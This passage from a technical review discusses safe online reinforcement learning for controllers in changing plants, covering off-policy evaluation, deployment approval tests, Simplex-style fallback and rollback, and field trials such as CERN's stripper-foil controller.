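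Both algorithms assume a finite list of states and actions, transition probabilities that never change, and either a known safe baseline or a large set of records from one. Their caution adds a loss that grows as 1/κ² when κ, the tolerated shortfall, is small, so halving κ can quadruple that loss. In simulations with five states and three steps per episode, neither algorithm broke the limit, but both stayed on the baseline for longer when the threshold was higher. In a version without a known baseline, Li and colleagues supplied 5,000 or 8,000 recorded episodes. A building with one episode a day would need almost 14 years to record 5,000.

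### When the baseline's score changes

The main setting of *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) treats the baseline's expected reward as known, because a company usually has plenty of data from its existing strategy. If the plant has changed since those data were collected, they give the wrong expected reward. For example, the rule might still use 100 as the baseline's reward when the true value is now different.

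| Baseline would now earn | Learner earns | Result under the old score | Learner compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 95 | Passes | 27% worse |
| 70 | 90 | Fails | 29% better |

In the second case, control returns to a baseline that earns 70. If the budget counts actual rewards, each baseline episode now uses up 25 of it, so the budget can never recover enough for the learner to resume control.

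Past success can also weaken the protection. A learner that earns 110 a day for 200 days builds up a budget of 200 × 15 = 3,000. If its policy then collapses and earns nothing, the rule allows this to continue for 31 days. Capping the budget, or clearing it when a change detector raises an alarm, would prevent this. Neither would correct the baseline's score, which must be measured under the same conditions as the learner's.

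### Alternating the two controllers

In a switchback test, two controllers take turns running the same plant. If the turns are short, a change in the weather affects both about equally. Lyft compared matching policies this way, and *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) cites a 1941 study that compared diets by alternating them for the same dairy cows.

The main difficulty is carryover, which means that one controller's actions still affect results during the other's turn. Suppose the baseline would earn 105 a day and the learner 95 if each ran continuously. On the first day after a switch, the building still holds heat from the previous turn, and either controller earns 100. With two-day turns, the baseline averages 102.5 and the learner 97.5, so the measured difference is 5 a day, half the real difference of 10.

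Discarding data from a burn-in period after each switch, here the first day, corrects this. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* proves that without a burn-in, the error under its model can't shrink faster than 1/∛T over T time periods, so halving the error takes at least eight times as much data.

The burn-in makes the test longer. If daily scores have a standard deviation of 10, a difference of 5 between the controllers equals two standard errors after 32 usable days of each. With two-day turns and one day discarded from each, this takes 128 days, and the season may change in that time. Longer turns discard less data but leave more time for conditions to change between turns. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes a series of tests to measure how long carryover lasts. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) varies the length of the turns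 at random, which can keep them from coinciding with a weekly cycle.

*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) advises caution when carryover is strong, switching is expensive or the system changes rapidly. A large furnace could have all three problems. Switchbacks also don't measure wear caused by the learner, because both controllers run the same worn plant.

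### Estimating the comparison from records

Off-policy evaluation estimates what one policy would have earned from records that another policy produced. The basic method is importance sampling, the reweighting of rewards that the NSD-RL detector also uses. For decisions that take a single step, the estimate is

Ĵ(π) = (1/n) Σ [π(a_i | s_i) / π_log(a_i | s_i)] · r_i,

where π is the policy under evaluation and π_log is the policy that produced the n records. For longer episodes, the method multiplies the ratios for all steps and applies the product to the episode's total reward.

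In *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023) check the conservative rule this way before every episode. They use a pessimistic estimate for the learner and, if the baseline's score is unknown, an optimistic one for the baseline. Uncertainty about either controller therefore makes exploration less likely.

Long episodes make the estimates unreliable. Suppose π_log chose evenly between two actions at each of ten steps, while π would choose the first action 90 per cent of the time. About one record in a thousand has the first action at every step, and its weight is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. These records carry 35 per cent of the total weight on average, so having one more or one fewer in the log can change the estimate considerably.

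The method also requires that π_log had some chance of choosing every action that π might choose. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, call this common support. Conventional controllers often violate this requirement. A PID controller always produces the same output from the same inputs, so its records contain no evidence about other actions. Evaluating the PID controller from a learner's records is no easier, because a learner that chooses from a continuous range almost never produces exactly the output the PID controller would. In both cases, engineers need a plant model or a live test.

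Importance sampling corrects for differences between policies but not for changes in the plant. Suppose there are 900 records from when the baseline's average reward was 100 and 100 records from after it rose to 130. Using all the records gives an estimate of 103 rather than 130. Using only the newest 100 removes this bias, but if the weighted rewards have a standard deviation of 100, the standard error rises from about 3 to 10. In tests on film ratings, Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023) found that including data from even one earlier 60-day period made the confidence intervals invalid (*Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*).

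Their remedy uses old records only to train a model that predicts rewards, then corrects the predictions with new records:

Ĵ(π) = (average predicted reward under π) + (1/n) Σ weight_i · (r_i − predicted r_i).

If the model predicts 100 and the weighted correction averages 30, the estimate is 130. A poor model makes the estimate noisier but not biased. Liu and colleagues add a regression that improves the predictions but introduces a small bias, which vanishes as new data accumulate. Their method assumes that engineers know when each change happened, which in practice requires a reliable detector.

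Whether to release a policy also depends on how it will perform next month. Shimizu and colleagues estimate future performance by giving weight to past periods that resemble the target period, such as previous winters when the target is next winter. This works well for a repeating pattern. If the boiler has aged since last winter, the estimate will be biased unless a separate reward model predicts the effect of aging.

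### Approving updates before release

Engineers can also test every update and release only those that pass. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) adopts a new policy only if the lower confidence bound on its gain is positive. In its simplest form, the condition is

(estimated gain over the baseline) − z · σ/√n > 0,

where σ is the standard deviation of the gain in a single test episode, n is the number of test episodes, and z = 1.645 allows a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a policy that is no better. With σ = 20, an estimated gain of 4 passes after 100 episodes, when the margin is 3.3, but not after 50, when it is 4.7. The test data must be separate from the data used to find the new policy, because the best of many candidates usually owes part of its score to luck.

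The same issue arises with success rates. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, point out that 10 successful landings out of 10 are much weaker evidence than 200 out of 200. If all success rates are considered equally likely before testing, the probability that the true rate exceeds 95 per cent is 43 per cent after the 10 landings and more than 99.99 per cent after the 200. Their procedure can approve a controller, reject it or continue testing, and an approval covers only the range of conditions tested.

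A learner also needs an accurate measure of success. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that an automated check of a robot's grasp can miss whatever its sensors don't detect, and that learning can then reinforce the error.

An approval test that assumes a stable plant can be wrong most often when change is slow. In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) compared such a test with SPIN, which forecasts scores for the updated policy and the baseline, and approves the update only if the lower end of its forecast range is above the upper end of the baseline's. They tested both methods in a simulated recommendation system with seasonal preferences, aiming to do worse than the baseline at most 5 per cent of the time.

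| Speed of change | Test that assumes no change | SPIN | Forecasting without a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 4.7% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 15.3% | 6.4% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 6.6% | 38.6% |

Faster change made the estimates noisier, so fewer updates passed the ordinary test and it made fewer mistakes. SPIN stayed close to the target, but it relies on the same assumptions as Prognosticator and gives no guarantee after a sudden fault.

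Strict tests can also stop useful learning. Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, calculate how many pairs of episodes are needed to show that an update has not lowered success on an old task by more than five percentage points. In their example, a standard test needs 4,229 pairs per comparison, even if the two policies never differ in outcome. A paired test counts only the starting conditions in which one policy succeeds and the other fails, and if there are none, 117 pairs are enough. But a building can't repeat the same week of weather, so for many plants the pairs would have to come from a simulator.

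When both tests judged the same updates in a simulated pushing task, with 2,000 test episodes per update, the paired test approved 31.6 per cent of them and the standard test approved none.

| Rule | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| Keep the original policy | 31% |
| Accept every update, training only on new data | 28% |
| Accept every update, training on old and new data | 100% |
| Accept updates that pass the paired test | 60% |

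Good training therefore mattered more than strict testing, although the task was simple and the learner always knew which version of it was active. Ma and Wu also show that comparing updates only with the original policy can miss the loss of later improvements. If success rises from 30 to 90 per cent and then falls to 26, the final policy is still within five points of the original. Their method makes an approved policy the new reference whenever the test shows that it is at least as good as the previous one.

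### DEPLOY-RL and the limits of a certificate

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) combines an approval test with a conventional fallback controller. The system first simulates a trained policy under sensor noise, delays and drift, concentrating on conditions that are likely in service and close to the boundary between success and failure. A neural network then uses the results to predict p, the share of service conditions in which the policy would fail. To correct for underestimates, the system adds q, calculated from about 500 other policies whose failure rates it has measured in separate simulations.

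| Decision | Condition | Example with q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | p + q ≤ 0.05 | p = 0.02 |
| Abstain | p ≤ 0.05 but p + q > 0.05 | p = 0.04 |
| Do not deploy | p > 0.05 | p = 0.08 |

If the system abstains, a PID or model predictive controller runs the plant. The formal guarantee limits the chance of approving an unsafe policy, defined as one that fails in more than 5 per cent of the specified conditions, to 10 per cent.

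Jang and colleagues tested the system on a detailed simulation of a paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. In the mill simulation, the paper's weight had to stay within 2 per cent of its target and its moisture within 1.5 per cent.

| | Paper mill | Tennessee Eastman | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed policies that failed | 3.7% | 5.1% | 4.4% |
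| Policies that received a definite decision | 89.8% | 87.2% | 88.6% |

The main competing method had a false-approval rate of 8.6 per cent and gave definite decisions for fewer policies. When Jang and colleagues adjusted the methods to decide on 85 per cent of policies, DEPLOY-RL's false-approval rate was 4.8 per cent and the closest competing method's was 7.2 per cent. Removing the option to abstain raised DEPLOY-RL's rate to 16.4 per cent. The fallback can also fail. On the same measure, the failure rate was 22.3 per cent for PID control and 11.2 per cent for a cautious version of model predictive control.

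The certificate no longer holds if the plant later changes. The false-approval rate rose to 7.2 per cent when conditions differed from the specified ones by 10 per cent, and to 19.4 per cent when they differed by 30 per cent. Repeatedly recalculating the correction from recent data reduced the 19.4 per cent rate to 9.2 per cent, still about twice the original rate. Engineers therefore need to monitor whether the plant is still within the tested conditions, and to suspend approval when it isn't.

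A policy update also invalidates the certificate, even if the plant stays the same. The new version needs its own test, which took 152 simulated runs on average. That may be practical for a weekly release, but not for a learner that changes its parameters every minute. The guarantee also assumes that the new policy comes from the same statistical population as the 500 calibration policies, which may not be true of a policy that has spent months adapting to one worn machine.

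## When should control pass to a backup, and what should be rolled back?

Testing before release cannot catch every bad update, and a plant may change the day after a policy passes. Operators then have three ways to intervene. A safety filter replaces a single action, but the learner still chooses the next one. Fallback hands the whole task to the baseline controller or another backup, for seconds or weeks. Rollback leaves the learner in control but restores its earlier parameters.

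Replacing an occasional dangerous action, such as one valve setting in a thousand, barely affects performance. But if the safety filter has to replace one every minute, it is in effect running the plant, and a filter designed only to prevent breaches of safety limits will probably run it badly. A backup controller does better, whatever caused the problem, as long as it still suits the plant. Rolling back the learned parameters helps only if learning caused the decline, which usually takes time to establish. It is therefore generally safer to switch to the backup first and restore earlier parameters later, once engineers know what went wrong.

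### The Simplex architecture

Most fallback schemes derive from the Simplex architecture of Sha and colleagues. It has a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe (here the learner), a simple backup that engineers have verified, and a decision module that chooses between them. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while the system ran, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025).

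Like a safety filter, the decision module has to act before the plant reaches a limit. The recoverable region R is the set of states from which the backup can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely. The module hands control to the backup whenever the learner proposes an action a in state s that would take the plant to a state f(s, a) outside R. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists several ways to check this. The module can simulate one step or, if the plant's behaviour is uncertain, compute every state it might reach in one step. It can also shrink R by the furthest the state can move in a step and hand over as soon as the plant leaves the smaller region.

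Suppose a vehicle drives towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and the backup simply brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It stops in

v²/(2a) = 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres,

so the module must hand over while the wall is at least that far away. (A real module would add the distance covered in one control step.) Now the brakes wear and give only 3 metres per second squared. The vehicle needs 16.7 metres to stop, but the unchanged rule still waits until 12.5. At the wall, the square of its speed is 100 − 2 × 3 × 12.5 = 25, so it hits the wall at 5 metres per second.

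A fixed margin of 5 metres would prevent this collision but not a similar one at 20 metres per second, where the same wear lengthens the stopping distance from 50 to 66.7 metres. Building the margin into the assumed deceleration works better. A rule that assumes 3 metres per second squared hands over control in time at both speeds, though it also interrupts the learner needlessly while the brakes are good.

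A learning controller that drives smoothly may go for months without braking hard, so brake wear can stay hidden. Occasional test stops would measure how well the brakes still work.

### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, a learner that proposed an unrecoverable action stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex returns control to the learner automatically and retrains it while the backup runs.

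The backup should return control to the learner only when another handover is unlikely to follow immediately. One test is to simulate the learner and the plant for a number of steps and return control if no handover occurs. Another, which Phan and colleagues used for a simulated rover, requires the plant to be well clear of the switching boundary. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the backup takes over when the nearest obstacle is within 0.41 metres. That distance allows 0.2 metres for braking, 0.2 for clearance and 0.01 for gaps between sensors. The learner regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which adds the distance the rover could cover in five steps.

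Meanwhile, the learner runs in shadow mode. It proposes an action at each step, a simulator calculates where that action would have led, and the learner trains on the result, with a large penalty for unrecoverable proposals. The penalty proved essential when Phan and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum. Policies trained only on the safe actions that replaced dangerous ones proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while policies trained on their own penalised proposals never did. Training only on the replacements gives a learner no evidence that its own choice was dangerous.

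The rover needed the backup in 456 of 10,000 runs. Phan and colleagues then tested successive versions of the policy, without the backup, from the same 1,000 starting positions.

| Retraining updates | Runs that would have needed the backup | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 |

Extending the original training by 3 million samples helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because retraining concentrated on situations where the policy had failed. In a simulated artificial pancreas, the backup switches off the insulin pump, since no controller can remove insulin already delivered. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600, though Phan and colleagues had deliberately undertrained the initial policy.

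In these experiments the plant matched the simulator and did not change. This match matters more for retraining than for switching, because shadow mode learns from the simulator's output. If the brakes wore but the simulator still modeled good ones, the learner would learn that braking late is safe.

### Checking a plan instead of proving a backup

Verifying a backup in advance is hard when the plant is nonlinear or the backup is itself a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with a check at every step. The learner proposes one command, and the backup adds further commands to complete the plan, such as "accelerate for one step, then brake to a standstill". The decision module simulates the plan and checks that the plant stays within its limits throughout and ends in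 a state that is safe indefinitely. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

Safety then follows by induction. The system starts with a safe plan, and the module replaces it only with another safe plan, so the system always has a safe plan to follow, however badly the learner or the backup behaves. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the learner always keeps control if all its commands are recoverable, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

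Black-Box Simplex was tested on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards one another, with neural networks as the backup. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet. Under Black-Box Simplex, the closest approach was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with 15, against a required 1,500. This narrow margin is efficient if the model is exact, but it leaves no room for an aircraft that turns more slowly than the model predicts. The module can allow for disturbances by computing every state the plant might reach, which took about 2 milliseconds for seven simulated robots. Engineers must still make the assumed disturbances large enough to cover wear. With the worn brakes above, a module that assumed braking at 4 metres per second squared would approve plans that hit the wall.

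### Handing over when the policy is uncertain

In Simplex, the switch to the backup depends on whether the backup can still recover. A controller can also hand over when it reaches conditions its training did not cover. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, applies this second test to local electricity networks, where a learned policy sets generators, batteries and transformers.

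The system trains several value networks, each of which predicts a probability distribution for the return. It measures how far they disagree by

(1/B) Σ W(P_b, P*)²,

where P_1 to P_B are the predictions, P* is their average and W is the Wasserstein distance, which for distributions of the same shape is the difference between their means. Predictions centred on 98, 100 and 102 give a disagreement of 2.7. On an unfamiliar day they might centre on 60, 100 and 140, which gives 1,067. The spread within each prediction is a separate quantity. It reflects ordinary randomness such as passing clouds, which more training data would not reduce, and it doesn't trigger a handover.

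Zhang sets the threshold using held-out states in which the policy does clearly worse than a reference policy. The threshold is the level of disagreement between networks that only a small chosen fraction of these states fall below. If that fraction is 5 per cent, the fallback covers 95 per cent of these known bad states. The rule doesn't limit how often good states trigger the fallback, so a policy whose networks disagree in almost every state would seldom be in control. The rule also covers only the kinds of bad states found in the held-out data, and it misses mistakes that all the networks share, because they cause no disagreement.

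When the neural networks disagree by more than the threshold, control passes to an optimiser that finds the cheapest settings within the power network's limits. It optimises each period separately, so it might empty a battery in the afternoon that will be needed for the evening peak. It also offers little protection against sensor tampering if it uses the same false readings as the policy. In Zhang's design, the policy stops learning once it is in service. A policy that kept learning would need a new threshold from time to time, because training changes how much the neural networks disagree.

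### A wrapper that inherits the backup's guarantee

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) uses the learned policy's value function to choose between that policy and a fallback. Its CALF-Wrapper is a small program around the trained policy and needs no model of the plant. It stores a reference value, initially the estimated value of the starting state. If the current state's value exceeds the reference by at least ν, the learned policy acts and the reference rises to the new value. Otherwise the fallback acts, though the wrapper still lets the learned policy act with a probability that shrinks over time.

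The guarantee concerns reaching a goal, such as a pendulum standing upright. If the value starts at −100, can't exceed 0, and ν is 5, the reference can rise at most 20 times. The random exceptions also stop eventually, because their probabilities have a finite sum. Once both have stopped, the fallback acts alone and brings the plant to the goal, if it can do so from any state. Malaniya and colleagues prove that the wrapped policy reaches the goal in the long run with at least the probability guaranteed for the fallback.

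Runs have a limited length in practice, so it matters how much freedom the learned policy gets. The table shows results for a simulated pendulum with a weak and a strong version of the learned policy. The weak version was saved at a low-scoring stage of training. Each figure covers 100 runs of 200 steps. The first column gives the minimum average percentage of steps that each setting aims to give the learned policy.

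| Controller | Weak policy: return | Reached goal | Strong policy: return | Reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | −373 | 100% | −373 | 100% |
| Wrapper, 10% | −376 | 100% | −203 | 100% |
| Wrapper, 50% | −675 | 72% | −220 | 100% |
| Wrapper, 95% | −1,051 | 2% | −306 | 84% |
| Learned policy alone | −1,096 | 0% | −341 | 77% |

With the strong policy, the 10 per cent setting did better than either controller alone. But the wrapper doesn't enforce limits during operation, and its proof depends on the fallback eventually taking over permanently. That suits a task with an end, like docking a vehicle. On a furnace that runs for years, the learner would eventually stop contributing unless operators restarted the wrapper. The wrapper also assumes that the policy and value function stay fixed, because a reference value from one value function means little under another.

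### Trouble at the switch

Switching between two controllers can cause problems even if each works well on its own. Suppose the learner holds a heating valve at 71 per cent to compensate for a weak boiler, while the PID controller's accumulated-error term is still at 50 per cent from the last time it ran. With the room at its setpoint, the other terms are zero, so the valve jumps to 50 per cent when the PID controller takes over, and the room cools. Engineers avoid this by setting the accumulated-error term to 71 per cent at the switch, so that the PID controller starts from the valve's current position.

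Blending the two commands, with the backup's share rising gradually, also smooths the switch but delays the backup's full effect. If the vehicle's braking builds up evenly from zero to 4 metres per second squared over one second, the stop takes 17.3 metres instead of 12.5, and the switching rule has to allow for the extra distance.

Control switches rapidly when the backup hands it back just inside the boundary and the same policy drives straight out again. Nesti and colleagues warn that this alternation can make a system unstable, and suggest dead zones, blending or hysteresis, which means separate thresholds for taking control and giving it back, such as the rover's 0.41 and 0.81 metres. Hysteresis slows the cycle but doesn't repair a damaged policy, which may then fail once an hour instead of once a second. Operators can also count handovers and keep the backup in control after, say, the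 third in a day.

The backup may be out of date. A PID controller tuned for a new boiler responds sluggishly once the boiler has weakened. The backup may also rely on the same faulty thermometer as the learner. Nesti and colleagues run the neural network and the backup in separate virtual machines on one computer, so that a crash or cyberattack on the neural network's side can't disable the backup. This separation doesn't protect against a faulty shared sensor. Their software can also shut down a misbehaving virtual machine and restore a trusted copy. If that machine held an online learner, restoring the copy would also restore old parameters, so operators might roll back a policy without intending to.

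While the backup is in control, the learner gathers no data of its own. It can train on the backup's records, but these cover only the backup's actions, mostly in safe conditions. The longer the backup runs, the less the learner's own data reflect how the plant now responds to the learner's actions. Shadow mode fills this gap only if the simulator is up to date.

### Choosing what to restore

The most recent checkpoint (a saved copy of the learner) is often a poor choice for rollback because alarms come late. At one episode a day, the CUSUM rule can take weeks to detect a fall in reward, so recent checkpoints may already be damaged.

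Choosing the checkpoint with the highest recorded score has a different drawback, because luck tends to inflate the highest score. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true score of 100, and each measured score has a standard error of 4. The highest of the 20 measured scores will average about 107. Engineers should therefore retest the chosen checkpoint on new episodes. They should also check the health of its network.

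The wrapper experiments show how much the choice of checkpoint can matter. Malaniya and colleagues tested 24 combinations of six settings and four tasks. With checkpoints from high-scoring stages of training, the wrapper earned significantly more reward than the fallback alone in 23 of them. With low-scoring checkpoints, it earned significantly more in one and significantly less in 15. The policy and its value function always came from the same checkpoint. It is sensible to restore both in a rollback too, because if engineers restore only the policy, the next updates will follow value estimates made for the damaged policy.

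Whether to restore the replay buffer as well depends on the cause of the decline.

| Cause | Parameters | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates on an unchanged plant | Restore a version from before the decline | Keep them, since they still describe the plant correctly |
| Faulty sensor or reward | Restore a version from before the fault | Remove or correct those made since the fault |
| Changed plant | Compare old and current versions before restoring anything | Keep those made since the change and reduce the weight of older ones |

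In the last case, rolling the buffer back with the parameters would discard the only data on the plant as it is now. Even in the first case, the buffer needs some older, successful records if the failing policy has filled it with failures. Phan and colleagues found that retraining was more stable when it started with the buffer from the original training and new records gradually replaced the old ones. With an on-policy method such as PPO, the restored policy has to collect new records.

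If only the policy's parameters are rolled back, the optimiser keeps its state from before the rollback. Adam scales its steps by a long-term average of squared gradients, which changes slowly. If gradients were 100 times their normal size for a long period before the rollback, steps will still be about 60 times too small 1,000 updates later. The restored policy will hardly learn, and an operator might mistake this for plasticity loss. Adam also keeps an average of the gradients themselves. This fades much faster, but for the first few steps it would still push the restored parameters in a direction computed for the damaged ones. The simplest remedy is to save the optimiser's state with every checkpoint and restore both. If no saved state exists, engineers can reset the optimiser and begin with a low learning rate, because Adam's first step after a reset is close to full size for every parameter,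 however small the gradient.

Restoring everything exactly can lead to the same failure again. The simulated ant that collapsed on an unchanged floor would probably collapse again if the same training resumed from its best checkpoint. The rollback therefore has to include a change, such as adding weight decay, lowering the learning rate or freezing the policy. Malaniya and colleagues kept their checkpoints frozen, so their results don't show how well training resumes after a rollback.

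An old version may also be wrong for the present plant. A heating policy saved in January was trained in cold weather, but before the pump wore out in March. Simulation with an updated plant model can rule out the worst saved versions, and a short trial under a safety filter can compare the rest with the baseline. A useful archive would include the original policy, the last few approved versions and one from each season.

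### A test of all the parts together

Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, in *How Reinforcement Learning Systems Fail and What to do About It* (2022), combined most of these ideas in one online learner for computer systems. It has five parts:

- an environment detector that recognises the current type of workload
- a single period of exploration for each new type
- a separate policy for each type
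- a safety monitor
- a default policy that takes over when the monitor detects danger.

The main case study simulates a website that distributes requests among ten servers. One request in ten takes ten times as long as it should. If a request hasn't been answered within a set timeout, the system can send a duplicate to another server and use whichever answer arrives first. A shorter timeout speeds up more of the slow requests but adds work for every server. Twice a second, the learner either sets the timeout between 3 and 300 milliseconds or turns duplicates off. It aims to reduce tail latency, defined here as the response time that 5 per cent of requests exceed. The workloads came from one day's traffic at a large web company.

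The detector uses request rates and processing times. The monitor takes control when any server has more than 50 requests waiting, and the default policy then stops all duplication. The learner gets control back once every queue has fewer than three requests.

A policy trained in advance on a different workload was no substitute for online learning. Its tail latency was 188 per cent higher in one workload, and 38 per cent higher in another, than that of a policy trained specifically for each. Removing or replacing parts of the system had these effects:

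| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No safety monitor or default policy | Latency up to ten times the worst level seen with them, and some runs never learned |
| Exploration only at the start | The learner handled new workloads badly |
| One policy for all workloads | The learner forgot earlier workloads when they changed slowly |
| A generic change detector | No better than a single policy with no detector |

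Learning failed without the monitor because long queues kept growing. Once every request waited more than 300 milliseconds, the system duplicated all of them, whatever the timeout, and this made the queues longer still. Only turning duplication off could drain them. The learner didn't discover this because it kept reaching longer queues than it had ever seen and never stayed in one situation long enough.

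Separate policies for each workload helped most when a workload lasted about as long as a policy needs to learn it. When workloads switched a thousand times faster, a single policy that could observe the request rate and processing times did equally well, because it trained on all the workloads together. Separate policies with the same observations did well at both speeds, even when the detector was wrong 10 per cent of the time.

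The longer version of the study, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (2022), also tests workloads that change naturally. On a gradually changing workload, the full system's tail latency was 22 per cent better on average than a single policy's, and up to twice as good. The full system also did better on a workload with frequent abrupt changes, where the single policy learned mainly from busy periods because their large latencies outweighed those of quiet periods.

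The generic detector learned a model of the plant and registered a new environment whenever the model's predictions failed. With its standard settings it created hundreds of environments, because web traffic is noisy even when nothing has changed. After the researchers raised its threshold from the default of at most a few hundred to 300,000, it misclassified the gradual changes and responded to the abrupt ones at random. This version also used a different learning algorithm, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the detector's effect. But the detector was designed for a predictable plant that stays in each condition for some minimum time, and those assumptions clearly didn't hold.

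The study also tested a single policy with a replay buffer in place of the separate policies. With a small buffer, the policy forgot old workloads. A large buffer contained so few records of a new workload that the policy barely adapted to it. Combining a large and a small buffer solved this problem, but the policy still forgot a workload that had been absent for a long time. With a separate buffer for each workload, the policy remembered the absent workload but adapted less well to a new one. No arrangement was best in every test, so one buffer rule may not suit all rollbacks.

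In the second case study, the learner chooses the quality of streamed video for five simulated groups of viewers. Each viewer's device holds a few seconds of video in reserve, and playback pauses if the reserve runs out. Without a safeguard, the learner at first caused pauses as long as the video. The safeguard therefore lets the learner choose only when the reserve is high, and otherwise uses a conventional algorithm called BBA. During training, the learner gradually gains control at lower reserves.

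Under this arrangement, the learner would see only comfortable situations and never learn to handle a low reserve. The study's solution is to give it a falsely low reading. Suppose the real reserve is 18 seconds, the learner reads 6, and the next four-second piece of video takes 8 seconds to download. The real reserve falls to 18 − 8 + 4 = 14 seconds, so the video plays without a pause. But a reserve of 6 seconds would have run out 2 seconds before the download finished, so the learner receives the penalty for a two-second pause. This works because simple arithmetic predicts the reserve. It would be much harder for a furnace, where nobody can calculate so exactly what would have happened at another temperature.

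With separate policies, the learner performed nearly as well as policies trained specifically for each group, and better than BBA, the conventional algorithm. With a single policy, it did not beat BBA, so BBA would have been the better choice without some protection against forgetting.

Both case studies were simulations with three random seeds per experiment. For the natural workloads, the researchers fitted the detector to the same traffic they tested it on, so the fit already covered the range of test conditions. Learning each workload took about 728,000 decisions, or four days at two per second, so a controller for a service whose traffic patterns change every week would spend much of its time exploring.

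Later experiments have combined some of the same parts, but with more information supplied to the learner. The learners in the Vanderbilt benchmarks were given the time of each change, and LILAC+ read the traffic conditions from its simulator. The follow-up to LILAC+ inferred the traffic conditions, but those conditions changed too quickly for the experiment to test retraining.

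## What has happened on real equipment?

On real equipment, network messages get lost, sensors are badly placed, and engineers cannot rerun the same day with a different policy. Few teams have let a controller keep learning under these conditions. Many field trials use a frozen policy, so they can show how changes in the plant harm a controller's performance, but not how continued learning harms it.

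### An ageing foil at CERN

CERN's Low Energy Ion Ring collects lead ions for the Large Hadron Collider. The ions first pass through a thin carbon foil that strips off electrons. The beam gradually damages the foil, which shifts the ions' momentum by about 0.06 parts per thousand a day. The ring then captures fewer ions, in extreme cases less than half as many. Operators have traditionally corrected the drift by hand and replaced the foil about every two weeks.

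During the 2025 lead-ion run, Rodriguez Mateos, Argyropoulos and colleagues, in *Online Reinforcement Learning for Stripper Foil Aging Compensation*, gave this job to a neural-network controller that kept learning as it ran. Once per machine cycle of 3.6 seconds, it could adjust nine settings:

- three phases of radio-frequency cavities, which control the ions' average energy and its spread
- two voltages of the electron gun in the cooler, a device that evens out the ions' speeds
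- four magnet settings for the position and angle at which the ions cross the cooler's electron beam.

The reward was the injection efficiency, which is the beam intensity in the ring divided by the total intensity of the pulses delivered to it. A weak ion source lowers both intensities, so the learner was not penalized for it.

The learner also received a time-of-flight measurement that tracks the foil's age, which made much of the drift an observed part of the state. Old records stayed useful because the team could align data from several earlier foils by age. They trained a model of the ring on these data and used it to pretrain one version of the learner. A second version started from scratch on the real machine.

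Both versions began at deliberately bad settings, with an efficiency of about 0.03. The pretrained version passed 0.20 after roughly 500 cycles (about two hours), and the other after about 1,500. Both then settled between 0.20 and 0.30, with the pretrained version consistently near the top of that range. In later tests from random bad settings, the pretrained version usually reached the target range of 0.25 to 0.30 in fewer than ten cycles (under 36 seconds).

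Training took so long partly because efficiency varied randomly between cycles, with a standard deviation of about 0.013. If two settings differ in efficiency by 0.01 and the noise is independent, it takes about 14 cycles at each setting for the difference to reach two standard errors, and the learner has nine settings to adjust at once.

The team dropped TD3, an off-policy method, because of policy collapse, in which the policy moved to extreme settings and stopped exploring. PPO was more stable but learned too slowly from one record every 3.6 seconds. They chose soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that also rewards randomness in the policy's actions. SAC's performance still tended to fall abruptly after early gains unless they took stabilising measures. The main one was learning-rate warm-up, which keeps early updates small while the replay buffer holds few records. Fixed ranges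 for the settings limited what the learner could try, but the paper describes no fallback controller or rollback.

These results are good evidence that a learner can retune the ring quickly, but weak evidence that it can follow an ageing foil. In two hours the foil shifts the momentum by only 0.005 parts per thousand, compared with about 0.84 over a two-week life, so the learner mostly recovered from errors the team had introduced. The trial also did not compare the learner side by side with operators or a conventional controller. Rodriguez Mateos and colleagues call for longer evaluations, and say that fine-tuning still takes too much beam time for routine use during tightly scheduled physics runs.

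### Drift on other accelerators

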